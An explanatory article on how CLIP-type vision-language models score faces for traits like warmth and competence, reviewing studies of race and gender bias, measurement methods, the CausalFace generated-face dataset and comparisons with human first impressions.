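# Race and gender in CLIP's judgements of faces, and harmful labels for darker-skinned people

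## How does CLIP match a face to words?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a family of AI models that score how well a piece of text fits an image. OpenAI released the first of them in 2021. CLIP can score any phrase against any photograph, even a phrase about something a photograph can't show, such as "a photo of an honest person". Researchers have tested phrases about character, ability and status on large sets of face photographs, and the scores vary with the race and gender of the person shown. Some models of this kind match certain groups with animal names or the word "criminal" more often than other groups. The size of these differences, and sometimes their direction, depends on the model, the photographs and the method.

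### Learning from captions

CLIP has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each is a neural network that turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Both lists have the same length, so one can picture them as two arrows in one space and ask how closely they point in the same direction. Cosine similarity measures this. For an image embedding a and a text embedding b,

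cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The value is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

In an untrained model these similarities mean nothing. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes how the model was trained. The team collected 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that came with it, by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 common words, phrases and names. They trained the model on batches of 32,768 pairs and went through the whole collection 32 times. For each batch, the computer calculates the similarity of every image to every caption, which makes a square table of about 1.07 billion numbers with the true pairs on its diagonal.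 It then adjusts both encoders slightly to raise the similarities on the diagonal and lower all the others. This training is called "contrastive" because the encoders improve by telling each right pairing apart from tens of thousands of wrong ones.

Nobody labelled what CLIP's training images show, so the only signal, as the overview *Generative Models* (2026) points out, is which text belongs to which image. CLIP can therefore learn from anything in a caption that helps to match it to its image, whether the caption describes what is visible or what the writer knew, assumed or thought about the person. If photographs of one sort of face appear more often beside the word "genius" or "suspect", an encoder that links the two will make fewer matching errors. Radford and colleagues call their image-text pairs unfiltered and uncurated, and write that CLIP learned many social biases from them.

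The first release included models of several sizes, whose names appear throughout the research. In "ViT-L/14", ViT stands for Vision Transformer, the type of image encoder, and L stands for large. The 14 is the width in pixels of the squares the encoder cuts the picture into. Other groups have since trained open versions on LAION, a family of public collections of images and captions from the web.

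### From similarities to probabilities

A model that matches captions to images can also classify images. The user writes a list of labels, puts each into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog.", and computes the embedding of each sentence. The image then gets the label whose sentence embedding is most similar to the image's own. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model has had no training on that list of labels. It works well for objects. The best of the original CLIP models reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training photographs.

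The wording around a label also affects the match. The bare label "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by adding "A photo of a" before each label, and another 3.5 by averaging 80 such templates. Two studies that put "friendly" into different sentences have therefore run slightly different tests.

To turn similarities into probabilities, CLIP multiplies each one by a scale factor and applies a function known as the softmax. With similarities s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ for n labels, and a scale of 100, the probability of the first label is

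p₁ = e^(100·s₁) / (e^(100·s₁) + e^(100·s₂) + … + e^(100·sₙ))

CLIP learns the scale factor during training. It started at about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. The example below uses a scale factor of 100 and invented similarities.

| Label | Similarity | Probability, three labels | Probability, first label removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a friendly person | 0.25 | 71% | – |
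| an honest person | 0.24 | 26% | 88% |
| a threatening person | 0.22 | 4% | 12% |

(The middle column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

The three similarities are nearly equal, but the probabilities differ widely. At a scale of 100, each 0.01 difference in similarity multiplies the ratio between two labels' probabilities by e, or about 2.7. At the starting scale of 14, the same photograph would have received probabilities of 40%, 34% and 26%. A probability of 71% can therefore reflect a very small difference in similarity, and a slight difference between two groups of faces can become a large difference in the labels they receive.

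In the last column, the probability of "an honest person" rises from 26% to 88% only because the list of labels is shorter. The photograph is the same, and "an honest person" is still about 7.4 times as probable as "a threatening person". The probabilities must add up to 100%, so they only show how well each label fits compared with the others on the list. Unless someone adds "none of these" to the list, CLIP can't reject all the labels, and it will rank one of them highest even if they are all absurd or insulting.

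*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study from OpenAI, calls the choice of labels "class design". It warns that with CLIP "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result". In the study's test on faces, adding "child" to the list of labels changed the results a great deal.

### Scores and forced choices

Studies measure how CLIP matches faces to words in two ways. Some use the similarity between a face and a word as a continuous score, and compare how well a word like "intelligent" fits the faces of different groups. Others use a forced choice, in which they give CLIP a list of labels and count how often each one ranks first. The two methods can give opposite impressions.

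Suppose face A has a similarity of 0.25 to "honest" and 0.24 to "dishonest", while face B has similarities of 0.23 and 0.22. B scores lower than A for "honest", but a forced choice between the two words gives both faces 73% "honest", because the softmax depends only on the difference between the two similarities. If face C scores 0.25 for "honest" and 0.26 for "dishonest", it has the same "honest" score as A but gets only 27% "honest" in the forced choice.

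One remedy is to build the subtraction into the score, as the Word Embedding Association Test does. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) explains that this test, first developed for words alone, takes an item's average similarity to one set of words and subtracts its average similarity to an opposed set. The subtraction cancels out a face's tendency to sit closer to all text, whatever the text means. Another method falls between comparing scores and taking only the top label. Agarwal and colleagues recorded every label whose probability passed a threshold, 0.5% in one run and 4% in another, and so caught associations too weak to produce the top label.

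Researchers disagree about which measurement matters more. Lee and colleagues report that some give little weight to differences in embeddings, because many studies have found that these differences do not always affect the tasks people use a model for. Others respond that nobody can guarantee they won't. For CLIP, differences in embeddings seem hard to dismiss, because the model uses the same embeddings for whatever list of labels a user writes. But a difference in scores does not by itself show how often a face will get a given label.

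### Race, gender and skin tone

To compare how CLIP treats different groups, someone must first sort the faces into those groups. Many studies use FairFace, a set of 108,501 photographs with seven race categories (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino) and two gender categories. Annotators assigned the labels by looking at the photographs, so "Black women" in such a study means people whom annotators took to be Black and female. Radford and colleagues, who used FairFace, call the categories reductive and say they kept them only to allow comparison with earlier work.

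Self-reported gender is different because only the person in the picture can supply it. Lee and colleagues mention one set of options for reporting it that includes transgender and non-binary people. Most research uses only male and female, and when participants have not described themselves, the annotators' biases enter the data.

Apparent skin tone is how light or dark the skin looks in the photograph, usually rated on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. The scale was made to estimate how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and it works less well for darker skin. Some studies use all six steps, and others merge steps one to three into "lighter" and four to six into "darker". The newer Monk scale has ten steps.

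Race and skin tone are related but different. Someone whom annotators label Indian may have darker skin than someone they label Black, two people with the same race label may be at opposite ends of a skin-tone scale, and lighting can make a face look lighter or darker. If a model treats faces labelled "Black" in a certain way, the cause could be skin colour, other features, hair or clothing, and researchers cannot tell which from race labels alone.

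### Impressions, bias and harm

Gender and race labels are at least meant to describe the person, but ratings of how "intelligent" or "honest" a face looks, which psychologists collect, record viewers' first impressions. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of systems that attach tags to images, lists character traits among the properties that nobody can determine from visual appearance. A high CLIP score for "an honest person" means that the picture resembles those that came with similar words in training, which is not evidence that the person is honest.

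This settles what "bias" can mean here. For many systems one can ask whether errors fall equally on all groups. Lee and colleagues describe a standard of that kind, equality of odds, and it needs a true answer for every case. No true answer exists for honesty in a portrait. What remains is a simpler standard, demographic parity, under which a label should be equally frequent in each group:

Pr(label | group 1) = Pr(label | group 2)

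For continuous scores the counterpart is an equal average. Bias, in the studies of CLIP's impressions, is a departure from that equality.

The well-known objection to demographic parity, that forcing equal rates makes predictions worse if groups really differ in the thing predicted, is much weaker when there is nothing in the picture to predict correctly. A better objection is that the photographs may differ between groups in other ways. If the women in a collection smile more often than the men, a higher average for "friendly" among the women might be mostly a response to smiles rather than gender. Studies can deal with this by changing one feature of a face and holding the rest fixed, but averaging over whatever photographs they have deals with it only partly, if at all.

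Equality is also not the same as harmlessness. A model that called a fifth of every group "criminal" would satisfy the formula above perfectly.

The harm in that case is called representational harm. Katzman and colleagues contrast it with allocational harm, in which a system unfairly deprives people of a job, a loan or a home. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group and how that portrayal affects the group's standing in society, so it affects all members of the group, not just the person in the photograph. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) distinguishes five types. The two that matter most for judgements of faces are stereotyping, where oversimplified beliefs about a group help to keep it in an inferior position, and demeaning, where a system casts a group as lower in status and less deserving of respect. The best-known example of demeaning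 is the tag "gorillas" that Google Photos put on a picture of Black people, where the harm came from the pairing because neither the tag nor the picture was objectionable alone.

A flattering label can also be harmful. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, count positive stereotypes, such as the "model minority" myth, as stereotypes. They also distinguish what a system does from its effect in the world, and define the harm as the effect, which is that a social hierarchy becomes more firmly entrenched. A gap in cosine similarity that no one ever sees would be a reason to expect harm, but calling the gap itself a harm would require further argument.

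### CLIP-type encoders in 2026

CLIP is old for an AI model, but people still use it heavily. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, lists OpenAI's ViT-L/14 version of CLIP alongside versions for fashion and biomedical images. The ViT-L/14 page, which includes OpenAI's *Model Card*, shows 6.4 million downloads in one month, though downloads don't measure the number of users. The *Model Card* describes any deployed use, commercial or not, as out of scope because the model's behaviour varies so much with the list of labels.

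Models like CLIP have many uses beyond classification. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) lists image search, detecting and outlining objects, and, above all, providing the image encoder for larger systems, in which a language model receives the encoder's output and answers questions about the picture. The model it introduces, Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2, is one of the main successors to CLIP, as is Meta's MetaCLIP 2. SigLIP 2 keeps CLIP's two encoders but changes the training, treating each pairing of image and text as a separate yes-or-no question instead of comparing it with the other pairings in the batch.

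Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, joined 70 image encoders to each of three small language models and tested all 210 combinations. SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP models scored highest. The best combination with OpenAI's original CLIP ranked 25th, with an average score of 49.8, compared with 55.0 for the top combination. These encoders differ in training data as well as in method, so a bias measured in one may be weaker, stronger or absent in another.

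Most multimodal models still start from a pretrained image encoder, but some developers have begun to do without one. Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, has an image encoder trained from scratch together with its language model, and a few other models have no image encoder at all. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, compared these designs using the same amount of compute and found that an encoder trained jointly from scratch did as well as a pretrained one.

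## How do race, gender and expression change CLIP's judgement of warmth and competence?

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used computer-generated faces that differ in one respect at a time, to separate the effects of race and gender from the effect of a smile. They scored 18,000 of these images against words for warmth, competence and related traits. The scores varied with race, gender and age, but the groups didn't form a simple ranking from favoured to disfavoured. Black women stood out most, with the lowest competence score of any group when they frowned and the highest when they smiled. It is uncertain how far these results apply to real people, because the researchers looked for some of the patterns in two collections of real photographs and did not find them.

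### A hundred faces in six versions

The images come from a project on face recognition, the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) argues that photographs collected from the world can't show whether race itself affects a system's accuracy. The groups in such collections also differ in uncontrolled ways, and the collections rarely contain enough people of every combination of race and gender. The paper proposes generating the faces instead, then changing one attribute while keeping everything else the same.

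Liang and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, a type of neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. A small change to the numbers makes a small change to the picture. They generated 100,000 faces and used a classifier to label their race and gender. They then calculated the boundary between the lists that produce male faces and those that produce female faces. Moving a list straight across that boundary changes the face's apparent gender, and the same procedure works for race. From each starting face, or "seed", they produced six versions: a White, a Black and an East Asian man, and a White, a Black and an East Asian woman. One annotator went through 1,000 seeds and kept 300 whose six versions looked realistic and had the intended race and gender. An algorithm then picked the 100 that differed most in face shape.

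Age and expression are varied in much the same way as race and gender. A separate program changes the lighting, and the generator can turn the head. Hausladen and colleagues named the collection CausalFace. They used 30 images of each version: the original, nine other ages, nine other expressions, seven other kinds of lighting and four other head positions. With six versions of each of the 100 seeds, the total is 18,000 images.

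This design supports causal claims. If the score for "competent" differs between the Black and the White version of a seed, the change of race caused the difference, provided that nothing else differs. However, Liang and colleagues warn that their method can produce visible flaws or alter attributes they meant to leave alone, and that this gets worse when they change several attributes at once.

Liang and colleagues checked the images by asking nine people to rate each one for age, expression, skin tone, perceived gender and how artificial it looked. The ratings followed the intended changes in all six groups, which is good evidence that the smiles look like smiles and the older faces look older. But the ratings cover 10,200 images, with five steps each for age and expression, whereas Hausladen and colleagues used ten steps. Hausladen and colleagues also describe the raters as diverse and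 from around the world, while Liang and colleagues say they could not ensure that their raters came from different regions.

Hausladen and colleagues found that a face's brightness changed slightly with its smile, but correcting for this made little difference to the scores. Other imbalances remained. Asian faces have the lightest backgrounds and White faces the darkest, and the male and female versions differ in brightness by about 4%.

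### Words from two theories

Many earlier studies of bias in models like CLIP used words the researchers chose themselves, often the names of occupations. Hausladen and colleagues took theirs from two psychological theories of how people judge each other. According to the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002, people judge a stranger mainly by the stranger's intentions (warmth) and ability to carry them out (competence). The three dimensions of the ABC model, which Alex Koch and colleagues proposed in 2016, are agency (power and socioeconomic success), beliefs (from conservative to progressive) and communion (which is close to warmth). Together the theories supply eight lists of words.

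| List | Words |
|---|---|
| Warmth | warm, trustworthy, friendly, honest, likeable, sincere |
| Competence | competent, intelligent, skilled, efficient, assertive, confident |
| Positive agency | powerful, high-status, dominating, wealthy, confident, competitive |
| Negative agency | powerless, low-status, dominated, poor, meek, passive |
| Progressive belief | science-oriented, alternative, liberal, modern |
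| Conservative belief | religious, conventional, conservative, traditional |
| Positive communion | trustworthy, sincere, friendly, benevolent, likable, altruistic |
| Negative communion | untrustworthy, dishonest, unfriendly, threatening, unpleasant, egoistic |

Each word goes into four sentences, such as "A photo of a friendly person." and "Cropped face photo of a friendly person.", and the results are averages over the four.

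Hausladen and colleagues used two theories to see whether their results would hold under both. This is a weaker test than it seems, because four of the six warmth words also appear under positive communion. Warmth and competence also have no lists of negative words, so a high competence score means that a face fits "competent" and "skilled" well, but the score doesn't measure how well the same face fits "incompetent".

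Each competence score is an average over six words. "Intelligent" is one of them, but the study doesn't report a separate result for it. "Skilled" and "efficient" are also about ability, while "assertive" and "confident" are more about manner. A smile could raise the average by making a face fit "confident" better, without changing how well it fits "intelligent". So the study shows that CLIP associates some groups more strongly than others with the competence words as a whole, but not that it associates any group with more or less intelligence.

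### Subtracting the plain prompt

Hausladen and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between a face and a sentence differs by group even when the sentence names no trait. For "a photo of a person", Asian women had significantly higher similarities than every other group, and Black men had significantly lower ones. The obvious way to measure CLIP's associations, comparing raw similarities for a sentence such as "A photo of a competent person", would include these differences. A reader could easily mistake Asian women's higher baseline for evidence that CLIP associates them with competence.

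They therefore subtracted the plain sentence from the trait sentence. For one face and one word, the difference score is

Δ = average over the four templates of [cos(face, template with the word) − cos(face, template without the word)]

and a group's score for a dimension is the average of Δ over all its faces and all the words on the list. Suppose that one face has a similarity of 0.25 to "a photo of a competent person" and 0.26 to "a photo of a person", while another face has 0.24 for both (the numbers are invented). The first face has the higher raw score for competence but the lower difference score, −0.01 against 0.

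The difference score also has a simple connection to forced choices. If the trait sentence and the plain sentence were the only two labels, and CLIP's scale factor were 100, the probability of the trait sentence would be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−100·Δ))

This probability is 50% for a score of 0 and 27% for a score of −0.01. So if a group has a high difference score for competence, CLIP would tend to match its faces with "a competent person" rather than just "a person".

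The subtraction also removes some accidental variation, so the scores within each group lie closer together. The six versions of a seed tended to have similar scores for the plain sentence, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.66. Hausladen and colleagues suspect that the background, hairstyle and face shape cause this similarity.

The difference that the subtraction removes can still affect people. A search engine that ranks pictures by raw similarity to a query will show fewer members of a group whose faces are less similar to any sentence about a person. Hausladen and colleagues measured this in the top 1,000 faces of such rankings. Black faces appeared about 38% as often as they would in an even split, and Asian faces appeared about twice as often. Men and women were split close to evenly.

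The researchers ran the same calculation on real photographs of adults whom annotators had labelled White, Black or Asian. They used 38,744 photographs from FairFace and 14,630 from UTKFace, another public collection with labels for race, gender and age. Black faces again fell short of their share, reaching about 24% of it in FairFace and 59% in UTKFace. Hausladen and colleagues took the high ranking of Asian faces as a sign of "favorable social perception". That seems too strong, since Asian women also came first for the neutral phrase "a photo of a person".

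Subtraction does not solve a further problem, which is that words with opposite meanings have similar embeddings in CLIP. Hausladen and colleagues compared the words within each list of the ABC model with those on the opposing list, and found that positive words were not significantly closer to each other than to negative words. As a result, a face that scores high for "trustworthy" will often score high for "untrustworthy" too. Both lists are needed to distinguish a favourable association from a general closeness to trait words, but warmth and competence have only one list each.

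### White as the default

The plain sentence can also show which race CLIP treats as the default. For each White face, Hausladen and colleagues compared "a photo of a person" with "a photo of a white person" and recorded which fitted better. They did the same for Black and Asian faces with the corresponding words. This measure, called markedness, is the percentage of faces for which the plain sentence fits better. The name comes from linguistics, where an "unmarked" form is the default.

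| Faces | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51% | 54% | 33% |
| Black | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Asian | 0.05% | 4% | 4% |

Naming the race improves the match for almost every Black or Asian face, but worsens it for about half of White faces. Hausladen and colleagues conclude that white is the default racial category in CLIP. The figures support this only as a matter of degree, since the other half of the White faces still fit "white person" better, and in UTKFace two thirds do. The word "white" may also be less strongly connected to faces because it is an ordinary colour word. Still, the gap between White faces and the rest is very large, and it appears in both real and generated photographs.

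Gender has no comparable default. The plain sentence scored highest for 3% of men and 7% of women in CausalFace, for 21% of men and 12% of women in UTKFace, and for no men or women in FairFace.

### What a smile changes

To isolate the effect of expression, Hausladen and colleagues first averaged the scores over all six groups. As a frown turned into a smile, the score for positive agency ("powerful", "wealthy") rose and the score for negative agency ("powerless", "poor") fell. The correlation between the two scores was −0.99, where −1 would mean that one always falls in proportion as the other rises.

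Evenly lit faces fitted nearly all the trait words better, good and bad, and faces lit from below fitted them worse. The scores for opposing lists had an average correlation of 0.93 across the different kinds of lighting and 0.79 across head positions. Hausladen and colleagues conclude that lighting and pose affect "legibility", meaning how readily CLIP connects a face to any trait, whereas expression affects which traits it connects the face to.

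The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker outside agency. The correlation between positive and negative communion under smiling was −0.54, which could be chance (p = 0.11). The scores for progressive and conservative belief, which are supposed to be opposites, rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.90.

The result on communion was weak partly because the groups responded differently. As smiles broadened, scores for negative communion, the list with "dishonest" and "threatening", fell for men, rose for Asian and Black women, and fell and then rose for White women. Men and women also differed clearly in their scores for negative communion and positive agency. Asian men scored highest on both lists and on conservative belief.

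Hausladen and colleagues call the result for smiling women paradoxical. They mention an earlier study of human raters, in which people's gender affected how honest they looked only when they weren't smiling. In CLIP they found a gender difference for the words about dishonesty but not for the words about honesty. They offer this as a hypothesis for psychologists to test on people.

CLIP gave frowning Black women the lowest scores of any group on seven of the eight lists. As the smile grew, their scores for warmth, competence, positive communion and conservative belief rose more steeply than any other group's. Their competence score went from lowest to highest, and their positive communion score ended up third.

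The seven lists on which frowning Black women scored lowest include negative communion. CLIP connected their faces less with "competent" and "friendly" than it did other frowning faces, but also less with "threatening", "unfriendly" and "unpleasant". This pattern probably doesn't reflect a penalty for frowning based on the stereotype of the angry Black woman, which should have raised their negative communion scores. When Black women smiled, their scores rose for both positive and negative communion.

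This looks at least partly like the effect of lighting, which makes trait words of every sort fit a face better or worse together. Frowning Black women's faces may be close to the plain sentence "a photo of a person", which lowers every difference score, or far from trait words in general. Agency is the exception, because frowning Black women had the lowest score for "powerful" and "wealthy" but not for "powerless" and "poor". That is closer to an unfavourable association. It is unclear whether the same is true of competence, because there is no list of opposites to compare it with.

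The pattern could still do harm. If someone used CLIP to sort portraits by how well they fit "a competent person" compared with "a person", smiling would change a Black woman's rank more than a White man's. But the scores don't show that CLIP judges frowning Black women harshly.

### What age changes

In the images that vary by age, every face has a neutral expression, looks straight ahead and has the same lighting. Men's competence scores stayed roughly constant with age. Scores fell for White women and fell more steeply for Black women, who had high scores when young.

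Black women's warmth scores were highest in youth, lowest in middle age, and higher again in old age. White women showed the reverse pattern, scoring highest in middle age. Black women's scores for positive agency and positive communion followed the same U-shaped curve. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that this curve might reflect the stereotype of the "strong Black woman", but add that competence shows no such curve and that the idea needs further work.

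The shape of these curves depends partly on the method. For each group, the researchers fitted a second-degree polynomial to the average scores at ten ages. Such a curve can bend only once, so even an irregular series of points will produce a U, an upside-down U or something close to a straight line. The overall rise or fall in a group's scores is therefore a more reliable result than the exact age at which the curve turns.

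These images don't show how age and expression work together, because CausalFace has no old smiling faces and no young frowning ones, apart from whatever ages the seeds happened to have. Black women's competence scores rise with smiling and fall with age, but these are separate results, and it would be a guess to say that a smile makes up for age.

### How large are the differences?

Hausladen and colleagues show the patterns for smiling and age as curves on graphs but give no effect sizes for particular groups and traits. To compare the attributes with each other, they picked two images that differed in only one attribute, such as the White and Black versions of the same seed, and recorded the absolute gap between their difference scores. They did this 1,000 times for each of the eight lists, for every attribute.

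The largest gaps came from changing the seed, which produces a different face of the same race, gender, age and expression. The scores of two Black women typically differ more than those of the Black and White versions of one woman, so a person's group is a poor guide to the score of any single photograph. This doesn't rule out bias, because the averages of two groups can differ even when individuals vary far more, and a system that processes many pictures will reproduce that difference.

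Smiling changed the scores more than age did. The statistical test found no clear difference between the effects of lighting and age (p = 0.06). Hausladen and colleagues take this as a warning for studies of bias that use ordinary photographs, because other attributes can change the scores as much as legally protected ones.

That seems right as a warning, but the exact ranking shouldn't carry much weight because it depends on how large a change is allowed. The researchers required the two images in a pair to be a minimum distance apart on the scale of age or smiling. A different minimum would have given different gaps, and there is no natural way to match a difference in age to a difference in smiling.

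The paper does report effect sizes for race and gender as a whole. Each figure below is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of the scores and averaged over the lists.

| Comparison | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White minus Black | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Asian minus Black | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Asian minus White | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
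| Male minus female | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.36 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.68 means that a randomly chosen Asian face will outscore a randomly chosen Black face about seven times in ten. With an effect size of 0.31, a randomly chosen White face will outscore a randomly chosen Black face about six times in ten. Psychologists usually call effects of this size small to medium.

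The effects in the table are also on raw similarity, without the subtraction. Part of the gap between Asian and Black faces, possibly most of it, already exists for the text "a photo of a person". So the table can't show how large the racial difference in warmth or competence is by the measure that Hausladen and colleagues prefer. It does show that the order of the groups is the same in generated and real faces.

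### Why do real photographs look different?

The finer patterns for age were less clear when Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis on FairFace and UTKFace. The six groups overlapped much more than in CausalFace, the steady progression from young to old within each group was harder to see, and the distinctive curves for Black women were absent. They could not repeat the analysis of smiling because neither collection has labels for facial expression. The study's most striking result, about frowning and smiling Black women, therefore comes only from generated faces.

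Hausladen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in expression, lighting and pose between the real photographs, which affect CLIP's scores and hide the effects of age, race and gender. They recall an early finding that commercial programs misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women more often than that of other people. They also cite a later study with generated faces, which attributed much of this difference to the test photographs rather than the programs. Pietro Perona, a co-author of the papers on CausalFace and on CLIP, also worked on that later study.

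The explanation is plausible, but only if expression or lighting varies systematically with age and group. Random differences would spread out the scores without shifting a group's average, which can still be estimated precisely with enough photographs. CausalFace has 100 faces for each group at each age, and FairFace has thousands of adults in all, although the researchers used equal numbers from each age range, which reduces the total. If older Black women in FairFace smile more than younger ones, for instance, the smiles could cancel out the fall in competence scores. That may well be so, and researchers could test it by labelling the expressions in FairFace and comparing only faces with similar ones.

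The other possibility is that the pattern comes from the generated faces. To make an image of a smiling Black woman, the generator has to change the starting face's race, gender and expression, and Liang and colleagues found that unintended changes get worse with each added attribute. If the generator makes smiling or ageing Black women look slightly wrong in a consistent way, that flaw will affect CLIP's scores and look like an effect of race and gender.

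The ratings offer some protection against this. In every group, raters thought more than 70% of the images looked real, and they saw the smiles and ages that Liang and colleagues had intended. They were less sure about the rest. Liang and colleagues dropped the most artificial-looking images from their own analysis, but Hausladen and colleagues kept the full set. People may also overlook flaws that affect an image encoder.

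In defence of CausalFace, Hausladen and colleagues point out that generated and real faces give similar results on six general measures, including markedness and the effect sizes above. This shows that CLIP doesn't treat the generated faces as altogether different, but it is weak evidence for the disputed patterns, because the measures average over all ages and expressions. A flaw that affects only the smiling or older versions of one group would hardly show up in them.

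The evidence isn't enough to choose between the two explanations. In all three collections, CLIP treats white as the default and gives Black faces lower raw similarity, so those findings are reliable. For now, the curves for Black women show only how CLIP scores one particular set of generated images.

A method between the two kinds of image may help. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues start with real photographs and edit only the facial features related to race and gender. Background and clothing stay the same, which keeps the picture realistic and the comparison controlled. However, the edits are made with a generative model and can introduce flaws of their own.

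Even if Hausladen and colleagues are right about the real photographs, the two kinds of test answer different questions. Understanding CLIP requires controlled faces, because they show what happens when only race changes. Checking whether a photo library will treat its users equally also requires real photographs, because they show how the pictures people actually take of a group will score, with all their differences in expression, hair and lighting. An effect that vanishes in real photographs may never cause a difference between groups in that library, but it could still affect an individual, such as a Black woman who doesn't smile for her portrait.

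### One model, three races

All these results come from a single model, OpenAI's ViT-B/32. It is one of the smaller original versions of CLIP and divides each image into squares of 32 pixels, so it works with less detail than ViT-L/14. Hausladen and colleagues caution against extending their findings to other models. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) offer some support for this caution in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*. They found that the size of a CLIP model's training dataset affects how closely the structure of its impressions resembles that of human impressions. A pattern as specific as the one for Black women's smiles could easily differ in a model trained on other data.

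The study also covers only three races and two genders. CausalFace has no faces meant to look Indian, Latino or Middle Eastern, and Hausladen and colleagues left these groups out of FairFace to make the collections comparable. They also merged FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian categories into one, while the "Asian" faces in CausalFace are all East Asian. The study doesn't distinguish groups within a race either. The researchers note that Mediterranean and Scandinavian faces, for example, both count as White, and suggest that future sets of generated faces could separate them.

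## Do CLIP's impressions of faces match human ones?

CLIP's impressions of faces resemble people's, but how closely depends on the trait. Wolfe and colleagues compared 43 CLIP models with several thousand human raters on the same 1,004 computer-generated faces. The models ranked the faces for happiness much as people did. Agreement was only moderate on who looks smart, and close to zero on who looks trustworthy except in models with the most training data. Agreement with human raters suggests that a model has picked up stereotypes that people share, but it doesn't show whether the model scores one race higher than another.

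### First impressions in people

People form an impression of a stranger's character from a face in a fraction of a second. Sutherland and Young (2022), in *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, review studies in which the apparent trustworthiness of a face helped predict consumer choices, online lending and death sentences. People seem to judge mainly whether the stranger means well and, secondarily, whether the stranger is capable. These judgements roughly correspond to warmth and competence.

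Face ratings averaged over many people are very stable. In *Face evaluation*, Todorov, Oh and colleagues report that two groups who rated the trustworthiness of the same faces more than ten years apart produced averages with a correlation of 0.88. Averages from 11 world regions had correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. Individuals agree much less. Differences between the faces explain under 10% of the meaningful variation in single judgements of trustworthiness. The rest comes from the raters and their personal reactions to particular faces. *Why is the literature on first impressions so focused on White faces?* argues that studies with mostly White faces and mostly White raters probably exaggerate the agreement between averages.

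The impressions are also poor guides to what people are like. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were. *Assessing the accuracy of perceptions of intelligence based on heritable facial features* (Lee, Hibbs and colleagues, 2017) found a correlation of 0.15 between how intelligent 1,660 twins and siblings looked in photographs and their IQ. In both cases, the impressions account for about 2% of the variation in the trait. In the second study, people with upturned mouths looked more intelligent, but the curve of the mouth had practically no relation to IQ.

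### A million ratings of generated faces

Wolfe and colleagues used human ratings from One Million Impressions, a dataset described in *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (2022). To make it, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues generated about 10,000 faces with a generative adversarial network and kept 1,004 that had no obvious flaws. They recruited 4,157 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each session, a participant judged 100 faces on one attribute by moving a slider, for example between "not trustworthy" and "trustworthy". The 34 attributes range from age and hair colour to "smart", "dorky" and "electable". At least 30 people judged each face on each attribute, which gives just over a million judgements.

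These faces are less controlled than the ones in CausalFace. They differ in age, expression, lighting and background all at once, and some look like children. The generator also produced too few Black faces. About 71% of the raters identified as White and 11% as Black. Peterson and colleagues warn that the ratings reflect the raters' shared stereotypes, not the real qualities of people who look like the faces.

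### Smart minus dumb

Nine of the 43 models are OpenAI's originals. Another 29 come from a project that trained CLIP on LAION collections of different sizes, and five have had extra training on pictures of faces. Wolfe and colleagues gave each model a task like the one the raters did. For "smart", a face's score is

score = cos(face, "a photo of someone who is smart") − cos(face, "a photo of someone who is dumb")

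Subtracting a face's similarity to the opposite trait removes its general closeness to trait words, which Hausladen and colleagues could not do for warmth and competence. Wolfe and colleagues did not use "not" to form opposites because CLIP tends to ignore negation and may match "a photo with no apples" to a picture of apples. For attributes with no natural opposite, such as "Asian" and "Black", they subtracted the similarity to "a photo of someone".

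The prompts therefore differ a little from the raters' sliders. CLIP's prompts used "devious" as the opposite of "trustworthy", while the raters' slider used "not trustworthy". A face can look untrustworthy because it looks angry, without looking devious, so some of the disagreement between CLIP and the raters may come from the wording.

To compare a model with the raters, Wolfe and colleagues ranked the faces by CLIP's score and by the average human rating, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. If no faces tie, this is

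ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is 1,004 and each d is the difference between a face's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

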